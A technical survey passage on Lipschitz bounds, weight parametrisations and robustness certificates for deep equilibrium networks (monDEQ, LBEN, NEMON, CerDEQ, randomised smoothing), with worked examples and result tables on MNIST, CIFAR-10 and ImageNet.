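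Building W takes one matrix product per update, which takes no more computation than the inverse that Peaceman–Rachford splitting needs anyway. The formula has 2n² free parameters for n² weights, but Winston and Kolter found that this redundancy had little effect on performance. In practice, the gradients of A and B can differ greatly in size because A enters squared and B does not. Winston and Kolter therefore replaced the two terms with gAᵀA/‖A‖² and hB/‖B‖, where g and h are learned numbers. The guarantee then also requires that g never becomes negative.

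The monDEQ formula leaves U and C free, so it sets no limit on the Lipschitz constant in advance. Revay and colleagues build the limit γ into W:

W = I − Λ⁻¹[(CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ)/(2γ) + VᵀV + εI + K].

Here U, C and V are free, K is any skew-symmetric matrix, each diagonal entry of Λ is the exponential of a free number, and ε is a positive constant. To check the formula, note that 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ is the bracket plus its transpose. K cancels, leaving

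(CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ)/γ + 2VᵀV + 2εI.

The LBEN condition subtracts the first term, which leaves 2VᵀV + 2εI, a positive definite matrix. In effect, the formula offsets large input and output weights with negative feedback. For one hidden unit with u = c = 2 and γ = 1, the formula keeps the feedback weight w below −3, and the bound |uc|/(1 − w) equals 1 at w = −3.

With a fixed ε, the formula cannot produce weights that satisfy the condition by a margin of less than 2ε, although Revay and colleagues state that it produces every W that satisfies the condition. This could matter because they set ε to 5 in their convolutional experiments to help the solver converge. With ReLU, however, the formula can still represent every function that the condition allows. Multiplying C by t and dividing U and b by t leaves the output unchanged, and replacing Λ with t²Λ then multiplies the margin by t², so a large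 enough t raises any positive margin to at least 2ε.

The extra terms add little training time. On MNIST, an epoch took 14.8 seconds for LBEN with γ = 5, 14.4 seconds for monDEQ and 16.1 seconds for an unconstrained equilibrium network.

### The NEMON formula

For the ℓ∞ condition, Jafarpour and colleagues use one free matrix T:

W = T − diag(|T|1) + γ∞I.

The vector |T|1 contains the sums of absolute values in each row of T, and γ∞ < 1 is the chosen limit on μ∞(W), not a Lipschitz bound. W and T have the same off-diagonal entries. The row value that enters μ∞(W) is the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries in the row. It equals Tᵢᵢ − |Tᵢᵢ| + γ∞, which never exceeds γ∞.

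Conversely, any W with μ∞(W) ≤ γ∞ comes from the T with the same off-diagonal entries and diagonal entries (rᵢ − γ∞)/2, where rᵢ is the row value for row i. The formula can therefore produce every matrix that satisfies the unweighted condition. It excludes matrices that need unequal norm weights η, such as the two-layer feedforward example, whose unweighted μ∞ is 3. For ReLU networks, this restriction again excludes no functions the network could represent, because rescaling the hidden units turns the weighted condition into the unweighted one.

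This formula takes the least computation of the four because it needs only row sums, whose computing time grows with n² instead of n³. However, if Tᵢᵢ is positive, it cancels out of W, so its gradient is zero and the value for row i stays at γ∞. A single such row keeps μ∞(W) at its limit, where the factor 1/(1 − μ∞(W)₊) in the Lipschitz bound is largest.

### The exact formula for S-contraction

Gokhale and colleagues prove that W satisfies the S-contraction condition with rate r exactly when

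W = 2√(1 − r)·EGR − E²R²,

where E is a positive diagonal matrix, R is symmetric and positive definite, and ‖G‖2 ≤ 1. In terms of the earlier condition, P = R² and Q = E⁻². Taking a Schur complement of the block matrix turns the condition into the requirement that

4(1 − r)P − (P + WᵀQ)Q⁻¹(P + QW)

has no negative eigenvalue. Multiplying by R⁻¹ on both sides shows that this holds exactly when the matrix E(P + QW)R⁻¹ has norm at most 2√(1 − r). Calling it 2√(1 − r)·G and solving for W gives the formula.

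The formula gives the rotation-like matrix W with rows (0, 1.5) and (−1.5, 0) when r = 1/4, E = I, R = √1.5·I, and G is the rotation with rows (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), which has norm 1. The factor 2√(1 − r)·√1.5 is about 2.12, so the first term has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), and subtracting 1.5·I gives W. With k in place of 1.5, and E and R still multiples of the identity, the same calculation allows rates up to 1 − k/2. This maximum reaches zero at k = 2, the limit found earlier for this matrix.

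In code, G = H(I + HᵀH)^(−1/2) for a free matrix H, and R = YᵀY + εI for a free matrix Y. This G always has norm strictly below 1, so the formula excludes only matrices on the boundary of the condition for the chosen r. The inverse square root makes this the slowest of the four formulas to compute, although its running time still grows as n³. Like the monDEQ formula, it leaves U and C free. The trained network has a finite Lipschitz bound because S-contraction implies the diagonal condition, but the designer learns the bound's size only after training.

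### A limit set in advance or a penalty

LBEN fixes its Lipschitz bound before training. NEMON limits only μ∞(W), so Jafarpour and colleagues discourage large bounds by adding a penalty to the loss. The bound itself, ‖U‖‖C‖/(1 − μ∞(W)₊) + ‖D‖, is not a convex function of the weights. They replace it with

½(‖U‖² + ‖C‖²)/(1 − μ∞(W)₊) + ‖D‖,

multiplied by a constant λ. This surrogate is convex in U, C, D and W, and it is never smaller than the bound because a product ab is at most ½(a² + b²). The two can be far apart: norms of 10 and 1 have a product of 10, but the surrogate uses 50.5. With ReLU, training can close this gap at no cost by shrinking U and b and enlarging C until the two norms match. The convexity is less useful than it sounds, since the classification loss is not convex in the weights and the surrogate is not convex in T.

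On MNIST, training with λ = 10⁻⁵ lowered the bound by two orders of magnitude compared with unpenalised NEMON. But choosing λ does not set the bound in advance, so a user who wants a particular bound has to train several networks and compare them. Because of the flat direction in T, the penalty may also have to act through U, C and D alone.

Jafarpour and colleagues also tried lowering the limit on μ∞(W) from 0.95 to 0.05, which reduces the largest possible factor 1/(1 − μ∞(W)₊) from 20 to about 1.05. A limit of 0.05 on ‖W‖∞ would nearly remove the feedback, and they did not try it for the network with ‖W‖∞ ≤ 0.95 because they expected a large loss of accuracy.

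Setting γ in LBEN gives more control over the bound, but not directly over robustness. Multiplying C, γ and Λ by 5 multiplies every term in the LBEN condition by 5, so the networks allowed at γ = 5 are those allowed at γ = 1 with all scores multiplied by 5. This scaling leaves the certified radii unchanged. γ therefore affects the radii only through training, where it acts like the temperature of the loss.

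### Convolutions

Image classifiers usually use convolutions, which apply the same small kernel of weights at every position. Written as a matrix, a convolution is a large W with many repeated entries. The CIFAR-10 monDEQ has 81 channels of 32 × 32 hidden values, so W has 82,944 rows, and storing it as a full matrix would take about 28 gigabytes in single precision.

Winston and Kolter make A and B convolutions, so W is also a convolution. The product AᵀA widens the kernel, so 3 × 3 kernels for A and B give W a 5 × 5 kernel. The formula can then no longer produce every allowed W of that kernel size. With one channel, A's 3 × 3 kernel has 9 free numbers, while a symmetric 5 × 5 kernel has 13.

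Peaceman–Rachford splitting also needs the inverse of I + α(I − W). If the convolutions are circular, meaning the kernel wraps around at the image edges, a Fourier transform separates this matrix into one small block per frequency. For the CIFAR-10 network, that means inverting 1,024 blocks of size 81 × 81.

Wrapping around makes pixels on opposite edges neighbours, which is rarely wanted. Winston and Kolter found little harm in it, but they also describe how to prevent it by adding a border (k − 1)/2 hidden values wide around the image, where k is the width of the kernel. The activation function sets the border to zero at every iteration. A function that always returns zero has slope 0, so it is slope-restricted and all the guarantees still hold.

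They also put several image resolutions into one W, with blocks that connect each resolution to itself and to the next coarser one. A and B need the same block pattern to keep the blocks from coarser to finer resolutions at zero, and the connection from the first resolution to the second becomes −2A₂₂ᵀA₂₁. The solver can then invert the diagonal blocks one at a time and obtain the rest by substitution.

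NEMON is easier to use with convolutions. If T is a circular convolution, every position in a channel has the same row sum, so W is a circular convolution with a kernel of the same size, and the formula can still produce every such W that satisfies the bound. Averaged iteration needs no inverse, so it does not require the Fourier transform. Zero padding with the same kernel would also keep the bound, since it only removes off-diagonal entries from rows near the edge, which cannot raise μ∞(W).

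Convolutions are harder to use in LBEN because its formula for W contains CᵀC. The output layer C is not a convolution, so W is not one either, and the Fourier method for the inverse fails. Revay and colleagues instead used FISTA, which needs an upper limit on ‖I − W‖2. They obtained one by bounding the convolutional part and the CᵀC part separately. To simplify the computation, they also made blocks of hidden units share one weight in Λ. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the steepest slope they found was 40% of the prescribed Lipschitz bound, which was looser than on MNIST. They suggest the shared weights as a possible reason.

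### Weights that depend on the input

In all the networks so far, W is the same for every image. Gokhale and colleagues let it vary, so that the hidden state solves

z = σ(W(x)z + β(x)).

Small feedforward networks take the image x as input and output β(x) and the free variables H, Y and d, where E = diag(eᵈ). The exact formula turns these variables into a W(x) that is S-contracting for every image, so the equation always has exactly one solution. However, the network must build a separate W for each image, whereas a monDEQ builds one per update and uses it for the whole batch.

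Making the weights depend on the input is meant to make the network more expressive. The usual conditions give an equilibrium network with fixed weights a single Lipschitz constant for all inputs. With input-dependent weights, the output can be locally Lipschitz, which means that each bounded region has a finite constant but there may be none that holds for all inputs. An example is one ReLU unit with W(x) = ½ sin x and β(x) = x. The feedback weight never exceeds ½, and for positive x the solution is z = x/(1 − ½ sin x). Its slope is about 4.1 at x = 2π and about 32 at x = 20π, and it keeps growing at larger multiples of 2π.

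As in the bound on weight changes in a monDEQ, the change in W acts on the current hidden state, so a larger state moves further. Suppose W and β have Lipschitz constants ℓW and ℓβ, and 2Λ − ΛW(x) − W(x)ᵀΛ has no eigenvalue below 2δ. Then

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ (‖Λ‖/δ)(ℓW‖z(x′)‖ + ℓβ)‖x − x′‖.

‖z(x′)‖ is bounded on a bounded region, which gives a local Lipschitz constant. Gokhale and colleagues assume that W(x) has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs because the feedforward networks that generate it do. This does not follow, because the formula for W(x) multiplies the networks' outputs together and exponentiates some of them. The conclusion still holds for images, whose pixel values are bounded, but ℓW has to be computed for that range and may be large.

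The table shows the accuracies they report, with the number of trained parameters in brackets where they give it.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBEN | 98.2% | 71.6% | not reported |
| monDEQ | 99.1% (84,000) | 74.0% (172,000) | 82.0% (854,000) |
| Input-dependent weights | 99.33% (89,000) | 78.27% (134,000) | 82.30% (134,000) |

Without data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images), the new network beats monDEQ by more than four percentage points with fewer parameters. With augmentation, the two are about equal, but the new network has less than a sixth as many parameters. The table omits the best monDEQ result, 89.0% with augmentation, which Winston and Kolter obtained with the multi-resolution version and about a million parameters. The LBEN figure for CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret because the October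 2020 preprint has LBEN results only for MNIST and SVHN, and the comparison omits the γ used.

The S-contraction formula is unlikely to explain the gain, because with ReLU and fixed weights, a monDEQ of the same width can represent every function that the formula allows. The input-dependent weights are a more plausible cause, though differences in training may also contribute. Testing the same formula with fixed weights would separate these effects, but the published comparison does not include this test.

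Gokhale and colleagues report no certified accuracy. Certifying an image requires a Lipschitz constant that holds throughout a ball around it, since the slope at the image may be much lower than the slope nearby. If L bounds the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the scores within distance ρ of the image, the certified radius is the smaller of ρ and margin/(√2·L). Suppose the margin is 1, and L is 2 for ρ = 0.1 and 4 for ρ = 0.2. The smaller ball certifies a radius of 0.1 and the larger one about 0.18, so the best ρ depends on how quickly L grows with ρ.

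## Certifying individual inputs more tightly

Networks with fixed weights can also benefit from a certificate that holds only near one image. A single Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest region of the input space, so that region limits the certified radius everywhere. For example, the ReLU unit z = max(0, 0.9z + x − 5) has the solution z = 10(x − 5) for x above 5, so its Lipschitz constant is 10. At x = 0, this constant allows z to rise by 10 when x rises by 1, but z actually stays at zero for every x below 5.

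The bias −5 keeps the unit off, but the Lipschitz bounds depend only on W, U, C and D, not on b. A certificate for one image can use b and x to determine which units stay on or off under every allowed perturbation. This computation must be repeated for each image, whereas a known Lipschitz constant requires only a division.

The potential gain varies between networks. In the convolutional network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, the slopes near the test images were almost as steep as any they found, so a local certificate would have gained little. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the exact range of each score over a box of inputs is never wider than the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant times the width of the box. This holds because the score takes its largest and smallest values at two points of the box, which are at most one box width apart. Computing the exact range takes too much computation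 for large networks, so the methods below compute a wider one.

### Lower and upper limits for every unit

Suppose each input value lies between a lower and an upper limit, collected in the vectors x_lo and x_hi. Write W⁺ for W with its negative entries replaced by zero and W⁻ for W with its positive entries replaced by zero, and split U in the same way. A slope-restricted σ never falls as its input rises, so a unit's lowest output comes from its lowest input. That input combines the lower limits of units with positive weights and the upper limits of units with negative weights:

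z_lo = σ(W⁺z_lo + W⁻z_hi + c_lo), with c_lo = U⁺x_lo + U⁻x_hi + b,

z_hi = σ(W⁺z_hi + W⁻z_lo + c_hi), with c_hi = U⁺x_hi + U⁻x_lo + b.

In a feedforward network, interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the lower and upper limits of each layer's values from those of the previous layer. In a network with feedback, the limits depend on each other and form a fixed-point equation with twice as many unknowns as the network's own.

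This doubled system can fail even when the original equation is well-posed. For one ReLU unit with w = −3 and a constant term between 1 and 2, the true solutions run from 0.25 to 0.5. The doubled system is z_lo = max(0, 1 − 3z_hi) and z_hi = max(0, 2 − 3z_lo). It has three solutions for (z_lo, z_hi): (0, 2), (0.625, 0.125) and (1, 0). The first gives valid but very wide limits, and the other two put the lower limit above the upper one.

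The fault is that the equation for the unit's lower limit feeds back its upper limit, although a unit cannot have two values at once. The mixed monotone method, which Jafarpour and colleagues introduced in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, corrects this by keeping the whole diagonal of W in the first matrix and moving only negative off-diagonal entries to the second. In the example, the two limits then have separate equations, z_lo = max(0, 1 − 3z_lo) and z_hi = max(0, 2 − 3z_hi), whose solutions are exactly 0.25 and 0.5.

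With this change, the NEMON condition also guarantees exactly one solution for the limits. Each row of the doubled matrix has the same diagonal entry as the corresponding row of W, and its other entries have the same absolute values, so the weighted μ∞ is the same. Averaged iteration finds the solution with the same step size and guaranteed rate as for the original network, and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. To prove that the limits are valid, Jafarpour and colleagues run the iteration for z alongside the iteration for the limits. If z lies between the limits before a step, it still does afterward, and therefore also when both iterations have converged.

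In the IBP version, a negative diagonal entry moves off the diagonal and counts with its absolute value. The row values become the row sums of |W|, so the same argument works only if the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of |W| is below 1.

Subtracting the equation for z_lo from the one for z_hi connects these limits to the global bounds. With d = z_hi − z_lo, the mixed monotone equations give

Md ≤ |U|(x_hi − x_lo),

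where M is again the matrix with 1 − Wᵢᵢ on the diagonal and −|Wᵢⱼ| elsewhere. The mixed monotone limits are therefore never wider than those from the ℓ∞ bound with M⁻¹. For IBP the same calculation gives I − |W| instead of M, which is the matrix in the entrywise bound of El Ghaoui and colleagues.

The table shows the limits for a two-unit ReLU network adapted from the mixed monotone paper. W has rows (−0.25, −0.25) and (0.75, −0.25), U has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), and b is zero. The first input lies between 0 and 1/3 and the second between 1 and 2.

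| Method | Limits on z₁ | Limits on z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.64 to 1.36 | 0.79 to 1.88 |
| Mixed monotone | 0.39 to 1.61 | 0.64 to 2.03 |
| NEMON's global bound, L = 3 | −0.50 to 2.50 | −0.17 to 2.83 |
| IBP | 0 to 2.17 | 0 to 2.96 |

(Jafarpour and colleagues print a narrower IBP box for their example, but it does not solve the IBP equations.)

Both units stay on for all these inputs, and the mixed monotone method gives exactly the same limits as the global bound with M⁻¹, so analyzing a single input gains nothing over that bound. If the second bias is −3 instead of 0, the second unit is off for every allowed input. The mixed monotone method then gives the exact limits, z₂ = 0 and 0.80 to 1.73 for z₁, while the limits from M⁻¹ still have widths of 1.21 and 1.39.

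Jafarpour and colleagues tested the methods on one fully connected NEMON with 100 hidden units, trained on MNIST with μ∞(W) ≤ 0. Checking all 10,000 test images took 2.25 seconds with the Lipschitz bound, 9.1 seconds with the mixed monotone method and 218 seconds with IBP. In their plots, the mixed monotone method certifies more images than the Lipschitz bound, but still far fewer than the network classifies correctly under attack, especially at larger ε. IBP certified no image at any ε they tried.

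The training condition explains why IBP did so badly. With μ∞(W) ≤ 0, every diagonal entry is negative and its magnitude is at least the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row. This strong self-feedback stabilises the network, but IBP adds it to the uncertainty. The experiment shows less clearly how much certifying images individually helps. Its Lipschitz certificate used NEMON's formula, which ignores negative feedback, so a global certificate based on M⁻¹ might have closed part of the gap.

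### Training on the interval limits

IBP works much better on networks trained for it. Certified training replaces the usual loss with an upper bound on the loss over all allowed perturbations. This bound is computed from IBP's lower bound on the correct class's score and its upper bounds on the other classes' scores, so gradient descent tightens these bounds while improving the predictions. For an equilibrium network, each training step must solve the doubled system and differentiate through its solution, so that system must stay well-posed throughout training.

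Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, use a formula for the weights that ensures their IBP-MonDEQ layer has exactly one pair of lower and upper bounds for every input box. These are the bounds that IBP would give for a weight-tied network of unlimited depth. Such bounds are unusual because IBP is typically unstable in deep networks. They report certified ℓ∞ robustness comparable to that of feedforward networks of similar size.

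*CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) instead requires the doubled matrix to have an ℓ2 norm below 1. The matrix acts on the sum of the two limits through W and on their difference through |W|, so its norm is the larger of ‖W‖2 and ‖|W|‖2. The larger is always ‖|W|‖2, so this condition also ignores the signs of the weights.

Li and colleagues enforce this constraint by replacing W with an approximation of the nearest orthogonal matrix after each update, then dividing it by √n, where n is the number of inputs to each row of W. The division is needed because taking the absolute values of an orthogonal matrix's entries can raise its norm from 1 to as much as √n. Dividing W by its norm would also enforce the constraint, but in their experiments this drove many of W's singular values almost to zero, leaving a network with fewer useful channels.

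In a fully connected layer with 400 hidden units, this scaling reduces ‖W‖2 to 0.05, so the feedback Wz is at most a twentieth as long as z. Such a layer behaves much like an ordinary feedforward layer, and it is unclear how much the equilibrium contributes to the results.

The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. CerDEQ stacks three equilibrium layers and has as many parameters as the seven-layer convolutional network. Li and colleagues quote the IBP-MonDEQ figure from Wei and Kolter.

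| Network | Epochs | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CerDEQ | 70 | 46.6% | 32.8% |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 70 | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| CerDEQ | 200 | 49.7% | 35.0% |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 200 | 48.3% | 34.4% |
| IBP-MonDEQ | 280 | not given | 33.1% |

CerDEQ's advantage shrinks from 1.6 to 0.6 percentage points with longer training. Its certificates are close to tight. In the best run, certified accuracy was 35.3% and accuracy under attack was 37.9%, so certified accuracy understates true robust accuracy by at most 2.6 points. CerDEQ's main weakness is ordinary accuracy, which is only about 50%.

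Orthogonal weights account for some of the result. After 70 epochs, the same equilibrium network reached a certified accuracy of 30.2% with weight normalisation and 31.3% with spectral normalisation, the latter about the same as the convolutional network. Orthogonalising the convolutional network lowered its certified accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%, so orthogonal weights do not improve every network.

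On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, CerDEQ certified 17.8% of images at ε = 1/255, against 17.6% for the convolutional network. At 8/255 the figures were 5.6% and 4.6%, and CerDEQ's accuracy on unperturbed images was only 12%. Li and colleagues describe the gain of one percentage point in certified images as an improvement of almost 20%. A training epoch for CerDEQ took up to 877 seconds, compared with 450 for a wide residual network trained with a fast version of IBP.

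### Keeping the relations between units

Bounding each unit separately discards information about which values can occur together. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) describes a small monDEQ in which W has rows (0.5, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), and U has rows (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). The network predicts class 1 if z₁ − z₂ is positive. At x = (0.2, 0.5), the solution is about (0.123, 0.085), so z₁ − z₂ is about 0.038 and the network predicts class 1.

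If each input can change by up to 0.05, the mixed monotone method bounds the change in each hidden unit at 0.025. These bounds allow the lead to fall to −0.012, so the certificate fails. The actual lead stays between 0.015 and 0.062, because no single input produces both the lowest z₁ and the highest z₂.

One way to keep such relations is to put the whole equation into an optimisation problem. In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU equation is equivalent to three polynomial conditions. For z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), they are

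z ≥ 0, z ≥ Wz + Ux + b, and zᵢ(z − Wz − Ux − b)ᵢ = 0 for every unit i.

Under the third condition, each unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. One could get an exact answer by maximising a rival class's lead over the predicted class under these conditions, with x restricted to the allowed perturbations. But this problem is non-convex and generally intractable because the conditions contain products of unknowns.

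Shor's relaxation makes the maximization problem convex. The unknowns are stacked into a vector v = (1, x, z), and the matrix V = vvᵀ contains every product of two of them. The relaxation keeps the problem's conditions, which are linear in V, and requires V to be positive semidefinite, but drops the requirement that V = vvᵀ. This admits extra solutions, so the computed maximum is at least as high as the true one. If the computed maximum is negative for every rival class, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

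Chen and colleagues build three semidefinite programmes this way. Their Robustness Model maximises each rival class's lead, which takes up to nine programmes per MNIST image at about 150 seconds each. The Ellipsoid Model solves one programme, in about 500 seconds, to find a small ellipsoid containing every reachable vector of scores. The Lipschitz Model adds the slopes of the ReLU units as unknowns and bounds the network's steepest slope over a large ball containing all the test images. It takes about 1,500 seconds and needs to be solved only once.

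They compared these models on the same monDEQ, with 87 hidden units and m = 20, using the first 100 MNIST test images. The product bound in the table is the simple monDEQ bound ‖U‖‖C‖/m, converted for ℓ∞. The last column gives the percentage of images the network still classified correctly under a projected-gradient attack.

| Perturbation | Product bound | Lipschitz Model | Ellipsoid Model | Robustness Model | Under attack |
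|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | 91% | 91% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.01 | 0% | 24% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 82% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

For ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.01, the Robustness Model certifies every image that the network classifies correctly, while the best global constant certifies about a quarter of them. The percentages are rough because they come from only 100 images (the 95% confidence interval for 24% is 16% to 34%), but this difference is far too large to be chance. At size 0.05, the true robust accuracy could be between 24% and 82%.

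The Lipschitz certificates could have been stronger, however. For ℓ∞, the product bound is about 824, and the Lipschitz Model's constant is about 109. The product bound is so large because the conversion multiplies by √784 = 28 and also uses the larger ℓ∞ norm of C. Multiplying the network's complete ℓ2 bound of 4.80 by 28 instead gives a valid ℓ∞ constant of 134.

Converting the ℓ2 radius works better still. A perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε is then safe if the margin exceeds √2 × 134ε ≈ 190ε, while the Lipschitz Model requires a margin of 218ε. The simple formula would therefore have certified at least the 24% of images that the Lipschitz Model certified at ε = 0.01, without a semidefinite programme. The ℓ2 results are also understated, because their criterion divides the margin by 2L instead of √2·L.

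The size of V limits how far these models scale. In the Robustness and Ellipsoid Models, V has 1 + p + n rows for p inputs and n hidden units, which comes to 872 for this network. In the Lipschitz Model, it has 1,937. Chen and colleagues report that their solver can handle at most about 5,000 rows. For CIFAR-10 with the same 87 hidden units, V would have 3,160 rows in the Robustness Model and 6,513 in the Lipschitz Model.

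Müller and colleagues built a faster verifier, called Craft, from abstract interpretation, a technique that runs a program on whole sets of values at once. Craft represents these sets with variants of zonotopes. A zonotope describes each hidden value as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that range between −1 and 1. Several units can share a variable, so the description captures how their values change together. The description is exact for the two-unit example because both units stay on, which makes the network linear over the whole input box. If a unit may be on or off, Craft has to approximate its output and add a new variable to cover the error.

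An equilibrium network is a loop, and standard abstract interpretation of a loop merges the sets from all iterations. The merged set includes states that the solver passes through on the way to the fixed point, which makes it too wide to certify the example. Craft bounds only the fixed points, by applying solver steps to a set until the new set lies inside the previous one.

At that point the set contains every fixed point that an allowed input can produce. For any such input, a solver started inside the set stays inside and converges to the unique fixed point, so the set must contain that point. Further solver steps keep these fixed points in the set, because a step maps each fixed point to itself. Müller and colleagues therefore continue iterating, which usually makes the set much smaller.

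Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is the bottleneck. The exact check is co-NP-complete, and approximate checks take time proportional to at least n⁶ for n hidden units, which is impractical above about 50 units. Ordinary zonotopes also acquire new variables at every iteration. Müller and colleagues' version, the CH-Zonotope, keeps the number of variables fixed and reduces the time for the check to order n³. Plain boxes need less computation at every stage but were too imprecise to be useful in their tests. They report that, on monDEQs, Craft is about 100 times faster than the previous best verifier, handles networks about ten times larger and achieves 25% higher certified accuracy.

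### Adding noise instead of restricting the weights

Every certificate so far depends on a condition on W. Randomised smoothing needs none, because it treats the network as a black box that returns a class. It defines a new, smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that the network predicts most often. (In this part σ is the noise level, not the activation function.)

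Let p be the probability that the network predicts class A when the noise is added to x, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. However irregular the network is, Φ⁻¹(p) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of x. Class A stays the most likely one as long as p is above 1/2, where Φ⁻¹(p) is positive, so the certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(p).

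With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. This is still a Lipschitz certificate, but its constant depends on the noise rather than the network's weights.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit for it from random samples. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues) used 10,000 samples per image and a failure rate of 0.001, which means each certificate has at most a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Even if all the samples agree, the lower limit is only about 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a user who wants it must also sample for every prediction.

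In return, the network can have any architecture. Gao and colleagues used MDEQ, a multi-resolution equilibrium network for images, and trained it on noisy inputs. The guarantee applies to whatever the solver returns after a fixed number of steps, so the network's fixed-point equation need not be well-posed and the certificate needs no allowance for solver error.

The drawback is having to solve the equation 10,000 times for each image. This took 12.89 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 88.33 seconds for an ImageNet image on an A100 graphics processor. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would therefore take about 36 hours.

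Gao and colleagues start the solver for each batch of noisy copies from the solutions for the previous batch. Because the copies resemble each other, the solver needs only one to three steps instead of 30. However, the confidence limit requires independent predictions, and reusing solutions makes each batch's predictions depend on the previous batch. If the solver never moved from its starting point, every sample would repeat the first prediction.

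To correct for this, the method reruns a random subset of the samples with the full solver. It uses the disagreements to estimate an upper limit on the share of the winning class's votes that the full solver would have changed, and discards that share before computing the radius. Each of the two statistical estimates uses half of the allowed failure rate.

The table gives certified accuracy for several ℓ2 radii, with σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 1 for ImageNet.

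| Dataset and solver | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full (30 steps) | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12% | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-10, serialised (3 steps) | 66% | 45% | 23% | 11% | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, serialised (1 step) | 63% | 45% | 22% | 12% | 1.79 |
| ImageNet, full (14 steps) | 45% | 39% | 33% | 28% | 88.33 |
| ImageNet, serialised (3 steps) | 44% | 39% | 33% | 28% | 27.48 |

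Simply stopping the solver early does not work as well. With five steps from a fresh start, the CIFAR-10 network certified only 32% of images at radius 0.5 and took about as long as the three-step serialised version.

Raising the noise level allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 gave an accuracy of 86% but no certificates at radius 0.5, because the largest radius it can certify is 0.38. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 48%, but 15% of the images had a certified radius of at least 1.5. Adding adversarial examples to training raised a smaller network's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22% to 30%.

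Gao and colleagues compare their three-step version of smoothing with published results for LBEN on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 36/255 (0.14), smoothing certified 62% of images and LBEN certified 36%. At a radius of 1.0, smoothing certified 25% and LBEN 4%. The networks and their training differ, so the gap is not due to the certificate alone. LBEN's guarantee is deterministic and requires solving the equilibrium equation only once per image.

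The ranking of methods changes for ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover changes of up to 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, and smoothing with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius that large. With σ = 1, converting smoothing's ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ would cover at most 15% of the images, whereas CerDEQ certifies 35% at 8/255. However, none of the interval or semidefinite methods discussed here has been applied to full ImageNet, where smoothing certifies 39% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

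## What tighter bounds did to accuracy and robustness

Comparing randomised smoothing with LBEN or CerDEQ mixes the effect of a bound with the effects of architecture and training. LBEN allows a cleaner test because a designer can change its Lipschitz bound γ and keep everything else the same.

### Lowering γ in LBEN

Revay and colleagues trained fully connected LBENs with 80 ReLU units on MNIST for 40 epochs, with γ set to 5, 1, 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. They also trained an LBEN with no preset bound, which had to satisfy only the diagonal condition. For comparison, they trained a monDEQ and an equilibrium network with no condition on W. All networks started from the same initial weights.

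The table shows the share of test images that each network misclassified, first without an attack and then under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes. The last column gives the steepest slope that an attack found, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Network | No attack | Attack size 5 | Attack size 10 | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition on W | 2.08% | 48.75% | 77.9% | 239 |
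| monDEQ | 2.04% | 55.8% | 88.6% | 7.75 |
| LBEN, no preset bound | 2.03% | 56.0% | 82% | 9.8 |
| LBEN, γ = 5 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% | 2.91 |
| LBEN, γ = 1 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% | 0.865 |
| LBEN, γ = 0.8 | 2.59% | 17.4% | 80.1% | 0.715 |
| LBEN, γ = 0.4 | 4.44% | 16.1% | 65.0% | 0.372 |
| LBEN, γ = 0.2 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% | 0.184 |

Lowering γ from 5 to 1 reduced the error at attack size 5 by 27 percentage points and raised the ordinary error by about half a point. Lowering it further to 0.2 reduced the error under attack by only five more points and raised the ordinary error by five. For attacks of this size, a bound of about 1 gave most of the gain in robustness with little loss of accuracy. Against attacks of size 10, the tightest bound still halved the error, from 85.5% to 42.6%.

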